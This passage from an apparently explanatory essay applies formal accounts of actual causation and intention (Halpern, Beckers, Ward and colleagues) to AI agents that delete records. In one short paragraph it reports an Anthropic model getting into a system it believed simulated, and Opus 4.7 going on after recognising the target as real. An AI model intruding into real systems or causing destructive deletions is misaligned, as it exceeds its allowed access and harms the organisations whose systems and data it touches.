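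In the monitor and reviewer case, it makes no difference whether we use the modified definition or counterfactual NESS. With U and V in the model, both count the monitor's miss as a cause and clear the reviewer. Beckers gives an example in which the choice does matter, a variant of the gun that nobody fired. In terms of AI agents, an administrator gives agent B permission to delete some records, expecting B to use it. B doesn't. Agent C, which acts only if B does not, deletes them instead. With A for the permission:

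- C = ¬B
- D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C

If we withdraw the permission and have B attempt the deletion, C does not act, B's attempt fails, and the records survive. Neither change alone saves them, so the permission is part of a cause under the modified definition. It is not a cause under counterfactual NESS, for the same reason that loading the unfired gun was not. The administrator expected B to act, so the condition about belief holds, and whether the administrator is responsible depends only on the definition of causation.

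Beckers seems right that the modified definition gets this wrong, since nobody ever used the permission. If a defender replied that parts of causes are not causes, then neither of two assassins who shoot at the same moment would be responsible for the death.

### Intention

An agent can know that its action will cause harm without intending the harm. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had the outcome been guaranteed anyway.

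Suppose an agent gets 10 points for freeing disk space and nothing for anything else. It runs a command that frees the space by removing temporary files, but the command also deletes the customer records. If the space were going to become free anyway, doing nothing would also earn 10 points, so the agent intended to free the space. If only the deletion of the records were guaranteed, doing nothing would earn 0, so the deletion was a side effect. But if deleting the records had been what freed the space, guaranteeing the deletion would also have guaranteed the 10 points, so the agent would have intended the deletion as a means.

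If the agent adapts well to changes in its situation, we can run the test without knowing its goals, by guaranteeing the outcome and seeing whether the agent acts differently. Ward and colleagues tried this on GPT-4, an early language model by current standards. Told to make a user say "banana", it stopped hinting once the user had said the word. But the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated a text containing dangerous instructions, but refused when the user claimed to know the content already. By the test's criterion, GPT-4 had intended to teach the user the content, but Ward and colleagues point out that the user's claim may simply have alerted it to what the text was.

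Intention depends on what the agent believes. When one of Anthropic's models believed a real system was simulated, it could intend to get into the system without intending to harm a real organisation. This excuse doesn't obviously apply to what Opus 4.7 did after it recognised the target as real.

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of the outcome in the agent's own model of the world, under Halpern's modified definition. They prove this by finding another decision under which the outcome would not have occurred, which establishes the stronger result that the agent's decision is a but-for cause. The decision is therefore also a cause under the original and updated definitions and counterfactual NESS, since all three count every but-for cause as a cause.

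But if an agent deletes a database knowing that a standby would otherwise have deleted it, that stronger result implies that the agent did not intentionally cause the loss, because the database would have been lost whatever the agent did. Ward and colleagues state the corollary behind this themselves. Beckers would hold the agent responsible, and the modified definition counts its action as a cause. Replacing the definition of actual causation would not remove the problem, which comes from the but-for test in the definition of intention.
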